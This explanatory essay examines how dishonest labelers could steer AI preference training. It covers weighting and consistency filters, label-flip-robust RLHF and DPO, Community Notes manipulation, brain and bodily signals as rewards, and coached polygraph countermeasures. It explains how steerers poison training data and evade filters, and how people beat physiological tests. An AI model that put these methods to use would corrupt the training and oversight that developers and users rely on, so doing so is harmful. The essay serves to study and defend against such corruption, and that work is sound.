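A driver who thinks congestion is 70% likely has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Honest reporting therefore maximizes their expected weight. But Hao and Duan show that some labelers can gain by exaggerating under Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with error.

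They measure performance by regret, the extra error compared with relying from the start on whoever turns out to be the most accurate labeler. After $T$ rounds with $N$ labelers, total regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

With five labelers, this is about 60 after 500 rounds, or 0.12 per round. After 50,000 rounds it is about 600, but only 0.012 per round. In a simulation with five labelers, the most accurate labeler held more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds.

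The truth can arrive late and be measured imperfectly. If the sensors are wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, a labeler's best report differs from their honest one by at most $\epsilon$, and average regret rises by at most $2\epsilon$.

The proof of honesty assumes that labelers care only about their own weight, so it doesn't cover someone who builds up influence in order to use it. Suppose the flat owner has been accurate for hundreds of rounds and holds 90% of the weight. The company then asks whether holiday lets have raised rents in the town. The other four labelers report 1, the owner reports 0, and the weighted average is 0.1.

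If official figures later show that rents did rise, the owner loses very little weight for the lie. With five labelers and 500 planned rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets $\alpha$ at about 0.054. One completely false report among the 20 questions in a round lowers the owner's weight by about 0.3%, and 20 false reports lower it by about 5%. The formula makes $\alpha$ smaller the longer the company plans to run the system, so with 50,000 rounds, even 20 false reports would lower the owner's weight by only about 0.5%. A small $\alpha$ keeps regret low because it stops the company from overreacting to bad luck, but it also means that an occasional lie barely reduces a labeler's weight.

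The lie carries no penalty if the question is which answer about lets is fairer, because the correct answer is never revealed. The company could instead estimate labelers' accuracy from how often they agree with each other, but Hao and Duan show that labelers can then get more weight for their labels by siding with the majority.

Capping each labeler's share of the weight would limit the damage, but the company would then rely less on the best labeler. The company could also keep a separate record for each topic, but it would need some verifiable questions on every topic. It should also give new accounts a low starting weight. Under the weighting rule, a labeler who said 50% every time would have a weight of about 0.001 after 500 rounds. If new accounts started at 1, anyone with a bad record could regain influence by registering again.

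### Filtering by consistency

Consistency filters don't need an answer key. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much each labeler's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by how much random selections of the same labeler's ratings varied. A ratio near 1 means the labeler was no more consistent about privacy than about a random mix of subjects. The researchers then simulated panels of five labelers and compared majority verdicts on whether each prompt was harmful.

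Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent half of the labelers, and on 11 when they included only the less consistent half. Together these make 18.6% if the dataset has about 150 prompts, so removing inconsistent labelers may account for only 17 of the changes. They do not establish whether the filtered labels would train a better reward model.

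A disciplined steerer would pass this filter easily. An honest labeler's harm ratings vary within a theme partly because some prompts are worse than others. A steerer who gives every criticism of holiday lets a harm score of 90 has no variation, and so looks like the most reliable person on the panel. If 10 of 100 labelers do this and the organiser keeps the more consistent half, all 10 stay and their share of the panel doubles from 10% to 20%.

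Repeating questions is at least a cheap way to find careless labelers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Training on data that contains lies

Other methods aim to bound the damage. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker may alter up to a given share of the comparisons in any way. If that share is 5%, their method fits a reward model, sets aside the 5% of comparisons that are least likely under the model, refits it to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

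The proven limit on the damage depends on how well the comparisons cover the behavior that matters. When the attacker's share falls from 4% to 1%, the limit falls to about a quarter of its previous size if the comparisons cover everything evenly. Under weaker coverage conditions, it falls only to a half or to about 70%.

Like other filters, this one may remove sincere dissenters. It also has little basis for setting aside the steerers' labels on a subject that nobody else has labeled.

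*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a filter that avoids singling out dissenters by ignoring who chose which answer. In the paper's simplified setting, the most that a flipped label can shift training depends only on how different the two answers are. The organiser can therefore calculate this limit for each pair before training and remove the $K$ pairs where a flip could shift training most, where $K$ is the largest number of false labels it expects. A gentler version gives these pairs less weight.

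Removing pairs also discards honest information, so the method's general guarantee is weak. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and up to 200 false labels. The 200 most sensitive pairs each have an impact of 1, and the rest 0.5. With no defence, the false labels could shift the average training signal by at most 0.02. If those 200 pairs are removed, the general formula guarantees only that the shift is at most 0.04. That formula never gives a smaller number than the worst case without a defence. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which can improve on this if the discarded pairs would have taught the model much the same as the others. In their experiments, removing pairs helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the sensitive ones.

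All of these methods need to be given an upper limit on the number of false labels. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers a stronger attacker, who sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, but the learner is still given the limit in advance. An organiser has no obvious way to find that limit. When Wu flipped a random 10% of labels, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Statistical tests could detect the change, but only with several trained models or a reference known to be clean.

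Wu also tested targeted flips of 30% of the labels. Flipping the most clear-cut comparisons left the reward signal largely intact, but flipping the closest ones nearly destroyed it. Dishonest labels on close comparisons are also the easiest to defend as a matter of taste.

### A rating system for divided crowds

Community Notes, on the social media platform X, is a large public system designed to resist one-sided voting. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. By June 2025 about 1.15 million people had given 133 million ratings. The algorithm assumes that each rating is roughly

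$$\text{overall average} + \text{rater's leniency} + \text{note's helpfulness} + (\text{rater's viewpoint} \times \text{note's viewpoint})$$

The algorithm estimates each note's helpfulness and viewpoint scores from the ratings, and publishes a note only if its helpfulness score is above 0.4 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5. A note that one side rates helpful and the other rates unhelpful gets an extreme viewpoint score instead of a high helpfulness score. The algorithm also ignores raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the eventual verdicts.

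A reward model built this way would favor the balanced answer about holiday lets if flat owners and residents both found it helpful. But the algorithm gives each person only one viewpoint number, which may mostly reflect party politics. If the owners come from both parties, their support for answer B could look like agreement between the parties.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, with activity spread across raters as it is on X. Even with honest, unpolarised raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. When 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, it published none of the helpful notes. The filter worked when there were few such raters, but when there were more, they shifted the verdicts enough to look reliable.

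A group that voted down only one side's helpful notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress them all, and it did not affect the other side's notes. When honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate notes from one side, as little as 5% was enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%. This drop could alert the platform, but only if it knew which side each note favored, and the algorithm's estimates of that can be poor.

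The simulation spread the dishonest raters at random across the notes. Real volunteers choose what to rate, and the average note has about 70 ratings, so an organised group might need far fewer accounts to suppress a particular note than the simulation suggests. There is less evidence about what happens in practice. Truong and colleagues cite reports of people rating notes down for political reasons, but point out that the platform's data don't show why anyone rated as they did.

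### Whose answers are in the key?

For value questions, such as which answer about holiday lets is fairer, the only possible answer key is the opinion of the organiser or of people it has chosen. Spot checks on such questions pay labelers to guess what the organiser thinks. With the $125 bonus and one check in ten, a resident who sincerely prefers B but is 90% sure that the organiser prefers A would lose $10 on average by choosing B. Steinhardt and colleagues' method has a similar effect, because it counts labelers as reliable only if they rank items roughly as the organiser does. If owners and residents sincerely disagree, the method favours whichever group's rankings are closer to the organiser's.

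An answer key based on the organiser's opinion suits Coyne's extension model, but not a panel whose verdict is meant to count. Using a survey of the town as the key would replace the organiser's opinion with the majority's, and people in the minority would still lose money for answering honestly. A company that writes its own key can also steer the panel toward the model it wants, without anyone submitting a label that the checks would flag.

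## Can bodily and brain signals take the place of chosen labels?

Rules, payments and checks all rely on labels that people choose to give. The alternative is to estimate people's preferences from involuntary signals. In small experiments, decoders have used these signals to predict people's judgments better than chance. But researchers built most of these systems for convenience or accessibility, and nobody appears to have tested whether they stay accurate when a labeler tries to distort the results.

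### Cheaper, richer or harder to fake

By the early 2020s, AI safety researchers were discussing the idea, hoping that brain-computer interfaces, which record brain activity for a computer to use, would provide more and better data. Half an hour of recordings might reveal more about a person's thinking than half an hour of typing, and a model might learn from a graded reaction instead of a yes or no. They also recognized that a recording means little until someone matches it to a known feeling, and that asking people for a score from 1 to 10 might work just as well.

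In January 2023, sixteen specialists held a two-hour workshop on how neurotechnology could help with AI alignment. Reward signals from the brain were one of their six main ideas. An online commenter on the results suggested that a crude human signal of disgust or fear might be more trustworthy than feedback from an AI model, especially if it came from many people, and that skin readings from a smartwatch might be enough. The commenter did not compare signals from honest people with signals from liars.

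Most of the experiments since then have had other aims. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, want cheaper labels, which they estimate from the brain activity of people who simply read. This saves people a click, but they still have to read, which takes most of the time when answers are long. Recording also takes time, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, needed a laboratory session of about an hour and a half to collect 130 judgments from each person. They want to help people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with motor neuron disease, for whom a slow channel may be well worth having.

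Richer labels would capture several reactions at once, such as approval, amusement and disgust. Current decoders are far from doing this. Zhang and colleagues' decoder classifies a reaction only as satisfied or unsatisfied, because the researchers consider decoding open-ended thoughts too unreliable.

The hope that bodily and brain signals will be harder to fake than chosen labels depends on the signals being involuntary. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the brain's responses to errors as involuntary, but presents this as a convenience, since a robot can learn from them without interrupting anyone. People may still be able to produce or suppress a response on purpose even if it normally happens without effort, as they can with blinking.

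### What the sensors measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It can follow changes within a fraction of a second, but each electrode picks up the combined activity of many brain cells, along with interference from muscles and eye movements.

Researchers have been particularly interested in one EEG pattern as a source of feedback, the error-related potential. This is a brief dip in the signal after a person notices a mistake, either their own or one made by a machine they are watching. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, argue that it suits this purpose because it occurs in many kinds of task and with sights, sounds and touch. Researchers have found similar responses in monkeys, in a region at the front of the brain that helps animals learn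 from reward and punishment. Some decoders search the whole EEG recording for any pattern that goes with a judgment, instead of looking for one known response.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood flow in the brain using a headband that shines infrared light through the forehead and detects changes in how much the blood absorbs. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) uses fNIRS because it tolerates movement better than EEG and locates brain activity more precisely. But blood flow lags brain activity by five to seven seconds, so it would be hard to tell which sentence of a chatbot's answer caused a reaction.

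Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, and many also measure the pupil, which widens with excitement and mental effort but also in dim light. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, which indicates arousal but not whether the person is pleased or annoyed. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) extends the term "intrinsic feedback" to potentially all such biological signals, though it concentrates on the brain. In this research, skin conductance has so far been suggested as a training signal more than tested, and Santaniello and colleagues list it among the measurements that future systems could add.

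### From a recording to a reward

Turning these signals into training data takes four steps:

1. **Recording.** A person reads an answer or watches a robot while sensors record the response. Software removes interference and cuts out the relevant stretch. Xu and colleagues used 0.8 seconds for each of the machine's moves.
2. **Calibration.** The researchers match some recordings to known judgments, such as clicks the person made or errors the experimenters had planned.
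3. **Decoding.** A model fitted to these examples estimates the judgment behind new recordings.
4. **Training.** The estimates take the place of labels or rewards.

Harada and Oseki calibrate their decoder much as developers fit an ordinary reward model. For each pair of texts, they minimise

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

where each $s$ is the decoder's score for a text and the brain activity recorded while someone read it. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with brain activity as an extra input. The decoder then ranks new pairs, and the researchers train a language model on those rankings.

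For robots, the reward can be simpler. Kim subtracts the decoder's estimated probability of an error from 1, so a move rated 80% likely to be a mistake earns 0.2.

The method still needs chosen labels, because the decoder is calibrated on judgments that someone has to supply. A dishonest labeler could corrupt those judgments too.

Decoding errors also make the labels less informative. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and a decoder reads each preference correctly 80% of the time. On average it will report 56 for A and 44 for B. The gap between their reward model scores then shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24, and an organiser needs nearly three times as many labels to be equally sure that A is ahead. Errors that mostly favor one side would do more harm, as with careless clicks.

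### Learning from people who watch machines

The first experiments used brain signals to help robots and game-playing programs learn, though the programs that decoded the signals were often only slightly better than guessing. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) reports a typical accuracy of about 60%, but the signals still sped up learning in a navigation task for five people the paper calls "successful subjects". *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020) reports similar results for four successful subjects in a reaching task. Both results come from people for whom the method worked, so they are weaker evidence of how well it would work with a typical labeler.

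Weak signals can help because their errors average out over many readings. If the errors were independent and each reading were 60% accurate, the majority of 101 readings of the same move would be right about 98% of the time.

These robots also had another source of reward. In the 2019 experiment, the brain signals trained a rough guide that led the robot toward promising moves, and the robot also learned from a separate reward for reaching the goal. Xu and colleagues gradually reduced the brain signals' influence during training, to just over a third of its starting strength after 80 rounds and less than 1% after 400. Misread signals might slow such a robot down, but they don't change its goal. In RLHF the labels define the goal, so there may be no separate reward to correct a mistaken reading of what people want.

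Xu and colleagues recorded five people watching a program play three simple games, including a maze. A decoder calibrated on one game also worked on the others, so researchers could calibrate it on a game with known mistakes and use it where nobody knows the best move. The feedback made training 2.25 times as fast.

They also argue that error-related potentials are more accurate than manual labeling. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched a program move through a maze and pressed one key for correct moves and another for mistakes. With 1.5 seconds per move, they identified 74% of correct moves but only 53% of mistakes. With half a second, the figures were 56% and 22%. These results exclude people who responded to fewer than half of the moves, who made up a quarter of the group given 1.5 seconds and 43% of the group given half a second.

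This comparison favors EEG because it compares people in a laboratory with anonymous online workers in a hurry. Most of the workers said they would need at least 1.5 seconds per move. Brain signals may well be better when feedback has to arrive within a second, as it might for a moving robot, but a labeler comparing two answers about holiday lets has no such deadline.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. They compared three kinds of reward:

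| Reward during training | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| For finishing the task, with penalties for collisions | 0% |
| The same, with feedback decoded from EEG | 39% |
| The same, with detailed guidance toward an ideal path | 54% |

Kim and colleagues call the second and third results comparable. That understates a gap of 15 percentage points, although results varied widely between runs. The decoder was between 70% and 90% accurate for most people, and the researchers had calibrated it on other people's recordings. In the thesis on the same experiment, Kim reports that giving the brain signals more weight improved learning further.

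However, nobody watched the simulated arm. The software replayed EEG recordings from an existing dataset, made while 12 people watched a real robot make mistakes. These recordings could provide information about the simulated arm's moves only if the software matched error recordings to bad moves and the rest to good ones. The researchers had also fixed the ideal path in advance. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn from a noisy decoder, but not that decoding revealed how people wanted this arm to move.

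Santaniello and colleagues collected new recordings from 25 people wearing fNIRS headbands. The participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When they only watched, the program in control sometimes switched to bad moves. Decoders then estimated from blood flow how well the program was playing. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of bad play a decoder catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

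| | Good or bad play | Good, bad or worst play |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |
| Calibrated on a group that includes the person | 67% | 46% |
| Calibrated only on other people | 49% | 29% |
| Calibrated on others, plus a little of the person's own data | 55% | 41% |

On new people, the decoder did no better than guessing. Adding a fifth of a person's own data raised its score, but only to 55% in the simpler task. The 67% may also be too high. Each recording window lasted five to seven seconds and started only a second or two after the previous one. Unless the researchers kept overlapping windows apart, the decoder could have seen much of a test window during calibration.

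Participants called some of the watching tasks boring, which may have weakened the signals. The researchers didn't use the recordings to train a program. Anyone using this method would have to calibrate the decoder on each labeler, which would give every labeler a chance to influence it.

### Learning from readers and viewers

Harada and Oseki describe their experiment as the first to use EEG to align a language model. They used recordings of 12 people who each read about 400 sentences from film reviews. Their decoder, the language model Llama-3-8B, received the text and the reader's brain activity for each word and had to pick the more positive sentence in each pair.

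| What the decoder received | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The EEG clearly helped, but most of the decoder's accuracy came from the text. Out of 1,000 pairs, the basic model would get 793 right without the EEG and 829 with it. Readers would therefore have limited influence on such a decoder, whether or not they were honest.

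Harada and Oseki then used the decoded preferences to train GPT-2-large, a small, old model, to write more positive reviews. It did about as well as when they trained it on human ratings or on the text-only decoder's choices. Since the text-only choices needed no reader, this is weak evidence for adding EEG. The task also defined the more positive review as better for every reader, even one who enjoys scathing reviews, so the decoder learned to recognise positive reviews rather than what the reader liked.

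*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) comes closer to ordinary preference labeling. Twenty-one people compared pairs of responses from models that handle both images and text while researchers recorded their EEG. The recordings contained some information about preferences, and matched the human labels better than labels from an AI model. Real EEG was consistently more useful than noise, but combining it with existing reward models worked no better than using the reward models alone.

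Recordings of bodily and brain signals that add no new information about preferences when everyone is honest could still be worth paying for if they are harder to fake than clicks. Otherwise, an organiser has little reason to pay for them.

Zhang and colleagues used EEG to guide image generation without retraining the model. Ten people looked at images made from written prompts and rated each one as satisfactory or not. A decoder predicted the rating from the EEG correctly 80.7% of the time. In the second part, the system showed someone an image and recorded their EEG. If the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt for another attempt, up to five times. The share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% with the older Stable Diffusion XL.

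These gains don't show how much the EEG contributed. The brain signal only determined whether the system tried again, and the changes came from the language model. The study compared the final images with the first attempts, but not with images from a system that made the same number of attempts without EEG. Rewriting every prompt a few times might have worked just as well. Only five people rated the results.

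The accuracy figure probably overstates how well the decoder would do on difficult judgments. Participants rated every image twice, and the researchers dropped the cases where the two ratings disagreed. This made the calibration labels more reliable but also removed the close calls where dishonest labels do the most damage to a reward model.

### Gaze and other brain feedback

Gaze is easier to record than brain activity, but a reward model that depends on it is harder to use in training. Unlike an ordinary reward model, one that takes a user's reactions as input can't score new answers until a user has seen them, as *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) acknowledges. Developers therefore have to show users the new answers in every round of training.

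One way around the problem is to have a program predict where people would look. Harada and Oseki cite an earlier reward model that used artificial gaze data of this kind. In *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals*, Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis propose recording people's eye movements while they compare answers, then testing the recordings against artificial gaze data. Artificial gaze data may improve a reward model, but it can't show whether a particular labeler is sincere.

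"Reinforcement learning from brain feedback" can refer to two different projects. One is a proposal to train language models on EEG. It would use calibrated decoders to estimate a listener's mental state during a conversation and turn the estimates into a continuous reward. Its designers describe this reward as involuntary but noisy, and note that the field lacks large sets of recordings from natural conversations. The other is an experiment in which Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, used live brain scans of ten people to adjust the images they saw. Their system learned which images to show in a scanner, not how an AI model should behave, so it isn't evidence that the EEG proposal works.

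### Do error signals need a right answer?

The robots and games made clear mistakes, but people who want to steer a chatbot will often do so on questions that have no correct answer. In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025) studied an intermediate case, in which 34 people judged whether faces were real or made by AI. Each question had a correct answer, but participants couldn't tell what it was, and their accuracy was about 50%. After each judgment, they saw what they believed was an AI system's independent verdict, which the researchers had programmed to disagree with them a quarter of the time.

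When the verdict disagreed with the person's own, the EEG dipped about 0.3 seconds after the verdict appeared, then rose, with the largest difference at 0.7 seconds. So people can show a measurable reaction without knowing the right answer. But the reaction depended on whether the verdict matched their own, since they had no reliable way to know who was right.

The pattern also differs somewhat from the one that robot experiments rely on. Roeder and colleagues found a sequence of responses that researchers associate with attention and unexpected events, and its shape depended on whether the person had just answered "real" or "fake". Disagreement was a third as common as agreement, so some of the effect may reflect surprise at a rare event. The differences are averages over many trials, so a decoder might not detect them in a single reading. Reviewers at *eLife*, which published the work,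 called its design incomplete and its task structure unclear.

If the finding holds for chatbot answers, an organiser could use such a signal to learn people's opinions, but not which answer is fairer. For example, a flat owner and a tenant might both react strongly to an answer about holiday lets because it differs from what each would have said.

### Whose judgment does the decoder learn?

What a decoder can reveal depends on what the researchers used to calibrate it.

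| Experiment | What the decoder learned to predict | Who decided the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a robot had made a mistake | The experimenters |
| Santaniello and colleagues | How well a program was playing | The experimenters |
| Harada and Oseki | Which film review was more positive | An existing set of labeled sentences |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a person was satisfied with an image | That person |

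In the first three experiments, an organiser could have checked an ordinary label against the known answer. Personal preferences are harder to spot-check, and the evidence on them is more limited. It comes mainly from the ten people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and the preference information in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*. Zhang and colleagues' prompts also mixed matters of taste with plain requirements, such as showing seven ice cubes and three coins. The researchers didn't report the decoder's accuracy on each separately.

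### Did anyone try to mislead a decoder?

No participants in the four experiments in the table were asked to fake a reaction or given a stake in what the system learned. Xu and colleagues designed their training method to withstand wrong feedback, but they had in mind mistakes in recording and decoding the signals. Comparisons with random noise show that the recordings contain information, but not whether a person could change it on purpose.

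High accuracy with cooperative participants doesn't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues' decoder used two seconds of EEG, ending 0.3 seconds before the participant pressed a button. Accuracy fell most when they removed the electrodes at the front of the head and least when they removed those over the areas that control movement, so they argue that the decoder detected an evaluation rather than the coming hand movement.

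That makes it less likely that the decoder was detecting the movement itself, but it may still have been detecting the decision about which answer to give. An honest participant's decision matches their real opinion, but the two differ for a flat owner who finds answer A fairer and is about to click on B. A decoder that follows the decision would then output B, just as the false label does. To find out which of the two a decoder follows, researchers would need participants who prefer one answer and report the other.

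## How well do people beat tests of skin, breathing and heart rate?

Nobody appears to have asked labelers to mislead a decoder, but psychologists have asked people to mislead polygraphs since about 1960. A polygraph records skin conductance, breathing, and heart rate or blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Examiners use it to look for lies or hidden knowledge, not preferences, so the research is only indirect evidence about chatbot labelers, but it does show how far people can control these signals on purpose. With some coaching, many people can distort their skin conductance enough to escape detection. Tests of breathing and heart rate have been harder to beat, though researchers have tried fewer ways of distorting those signals.

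### Two tests that depend on a contrast

No bodily response is unique to lying. Fear, surprise and effort can all make the palms sweat, and some people sweat more than others whatever they are asked. Examiners therefore compare a person's responses to different questions in the same session.

American police mostly use the comparison question test. The examiner asks relevant questions about the offence, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?", and comparison questions that most people would answer with a small lie, such as "Have you ever lied to get out of trouble?" A thief should react more strongly to the relevant questions, and an innocent person to the comparison questions. In *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, Ben-Shakhar (2012) objects that an accusation may alarm an innocent suspect as much as a guilty one, and writes that most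 researchers think the test lacks a scientific foundation. In *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) defend it, citing high accuracy in laboratory and field studies.

The concealed information test (CIT) is designed to detect knowledge rather than lies. An examiner might ask which hat a murderer left at the scene, then name a baseball cap, a beret, a straw hat and two others. The correct item is called the probe, and the others are called irrelevants. To an innocent person, all five are equally plausible. Someone who knows about the crime recognises the probe and shows an orienting response, the body's reaction to anything new or significant. They sweat more, their heart slows and their breathing becomes shallower.

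If the details of the crime haven't leaked, an innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the probe on one question, and a 1 in 625 chance of doing so on all four questions in a four-question test. Japanese police give about 5,000 of these tests a year, but police in Western countries rarely use them.

Both tests work fairly well on people who don't know how to beat them. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review of 52 sets of laboratory results, found a median accuracy of 0.88 for the CIT and 0.85 for the comparison question test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

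### Why staying calm is a poor strategy

A countermeasure is a deliberate physical or mental act meant to distort the measurement. The obvious one is to relax, but this reduces every response, while the examiner is looking for differences between them. Elaad and Zvi (2019), in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, follow common practice and convert each response $x$ to a standard score,

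$$z = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of that person's responses to the question and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose someone gives these skin responses to a probe and four irrelevants:

| | Probe | Irrelevants | Probe's standard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Every response halved | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.15 | 1.9 |
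| Two irrelevants raised | 0.8 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6 |

Halving every response leaves the score unchanged. Raising the responses to two of the irrelevant items cuts the score by more than two thirds, and the probe no longer gets the largest response. The comparison question test has the same weakness. Honts and colleagues point out that suppressing every response would at worst give an inconclusive result, and that passing requires larger responses to the comparison questions than to the relevant ones.

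Suppressing only the response to the probe would also work in principle, but it means stopping an automatic reaction. Elaad and Ben-Shakhar (1991), in *Effects of mental countermeasures on psychophysiological detection in the guilty knowledge test*, ran two experiments in which people tried to detach themselves mentally from the CIT. People who did this throughout the test became harder to detect, but those who did it only for the probe tended to become easier to detect, perhaps because singling it out made it more significant. Ignoring the whole test can do more than shrink every response, because a person who hardly attends to any of the items may not react to the probe in the first place.

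Raising a response is easier, because a person can produce one by tensing a muscle, causing themselves mild pain, recalling an emotional event or doing mental arithmetic. In the CIT, only a person with the hidden knowledge can tell which items are irrelevant, so the knowledge the test is meant to detect also helps them beat it.

### What people try without coaching

People who choose their own strategy tend to choose the weaker one. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988) reports four mock-crime experiments with 65 people. Some participants acted out a crime and then took a comparison question test, and all participants could earn a cash reward for appearing truthful. Of the guilty participants, 60% said they had tried to beat the test, mostly by relaxing or controlling their breathing, but their attempts had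 no detectable effect.

The 2001 experiment by Honts and colleagues was larger, with 192 participants. Half of them stole an envelope containing $1 from an office door, and anyone who passed the test got a $1 bonus. About 90% of the guilty and 46% of the innocent tried some countermeasure. Countermeasures didn't help the guilty. Negative scores indicate deception, and innocent participants who tried countermeasures scored −3.9 on average, compared with 4.6 for those who didn't.

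Honts and colleagues conclude that countermeasures harm innocent people, but participants chose whether to use them. Nervous people may have been more likely both to use countermeasures and to react strongly to an accusation, which would produce the same result even if the countermeasures had no effect.

Reading about the test doesn't seem to be enough to beat it either. Honts and Alloway (2007), in *Information does not affect the validity of a comparison question test*, gave people the kind of detailed advice available online, and the test remained as accurate as before.

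### What people can do with coaching

Honts and his coworkers got very different results when research assistants coached the guilty participants in person, as a hostile intelligence service might prepare its agents. Their comparison question experiments of 1985 and 1987 tested physical acts, and the 1994 experiment added mental ones. About half of the coached participants beat the test. In *The Guilty Knowledge Test (GKT) as an Application of Psychophysiology*, Ben-Shakhar and Elaad put examiners' error rates on such participants at 50% to 70%. The coaching was brief, so participants didn't need unusual talent or long practice to beat the test.

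In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (1996), Honts, Devitt and colleagues extended this to the CIT in a mock-crime experiment with 40 participants. Some participants with hidden knowledge learned either to press their toes to the floor or to count backward by sevens. Both techniques made the test less accurate, but pressing the toes had the larger effect.

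Ben-Shakhar and Dolev (1996), in *Psychophysiological detection through the guilty knowledge technique*, tested a purely mental method of beating the CIT. They compared an innocent group with three guilty groups. The first guilty group had no instructions, the second learned to relive emotional events from their past during the irrelevant questions, and the third learned the same method and had a chance to practise it. The method significantly weakened detection from skin conductance, and practice made no difference.

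The earliest studies disagreed about whether countermeasures work. In 1960 the psychologist David Lykken, whose work first drew wide attention to the CIT, found that they had no effect on skin responses. He asked 20 people about 25 biographical details and correctly identified every person. Nobody escaped identification, perhaps because that would have required distorting the responses to many of the questions. Two years later, Joseph Kubis found that some mental countermeasures reduced the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council cites his study as part of the evidence that mental methods work mainly by changing skin conductance.

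### Skin against breathing

Ben-Shakhar and Dolev also measured breathing, and the mental countermeasure had no effect on the breathing results. They used respiration line length, which is the length of the line that a person's breathing traces on the chart in a fixed time. The line gets shorter when breathing becomes shallower or slower. In the 1996 experiment by Honts, Devitt and colleagues, the breathing results were also the same with and without countermeasures.

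Two later studies make the comparison more systematic. Peth, Suchotzki and Gamer divided 60 people who had committed a mock crime into three groups, which used physical, mental or no countermeasures, for *Influence of countermeasures on the validity of the Concealed Information Test* (2016). *The Effects of Mental Countermeasures on Psychophysiological Memory Detection* (2023), by researchers at the Hebrew University, tested one mental technique aimed at skin conductance and a new one aimed at breathing and heart rate. The table also includes a 2009 experiment by Elaad and Ben-Shakhar, which Elaad and Zvi summarise.

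| CIT experiment | Countermeasure | Detection from skin conductance | Detection from breathing | Detection from heart rate or pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honts, Devitt and colleagues, 1996 | Physical and mental | Weaker | No change | |
| Ben-Shakhar and Dolev, 1996 | Mental | Weaker | No change | |
| Elaad and Ben-Shakhar, 2009 | Physical | Weaker | Small effect | Small effect |
| Peth and colleagues, 2016 | Physical and mental | Most affected of the three | Less affected | Less affected |
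| Hebrew University, 2023 | Mental | Weaker | No change | No change |

The results for skin conductance aren't entirely consistent, because in the 2009 experiment it resisted mental countermeasures.

The 2023 study suggests why the measures differ. Skin conductance reflects orienting, and people can orient toward an irrelevant item by giving it private importance. Breathing and heart rate seem to reflect people's attempts to suppress their arousal when they recognise the probe, which they apparently do by instinct and find hard to stop.

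Most of these countermeasures aimed to produce a reaction in the skin, which may explain why breathing resists them best. There is little reason to expect mental arithmetic, for example, to change breathing in the same way. The 2023 study did target breathing, but it tested only one new technique, and another might succeed. Breathing is also the one polygraph measure that people can control directly, so a person can choose to breathe differently, though an examiner may notice.

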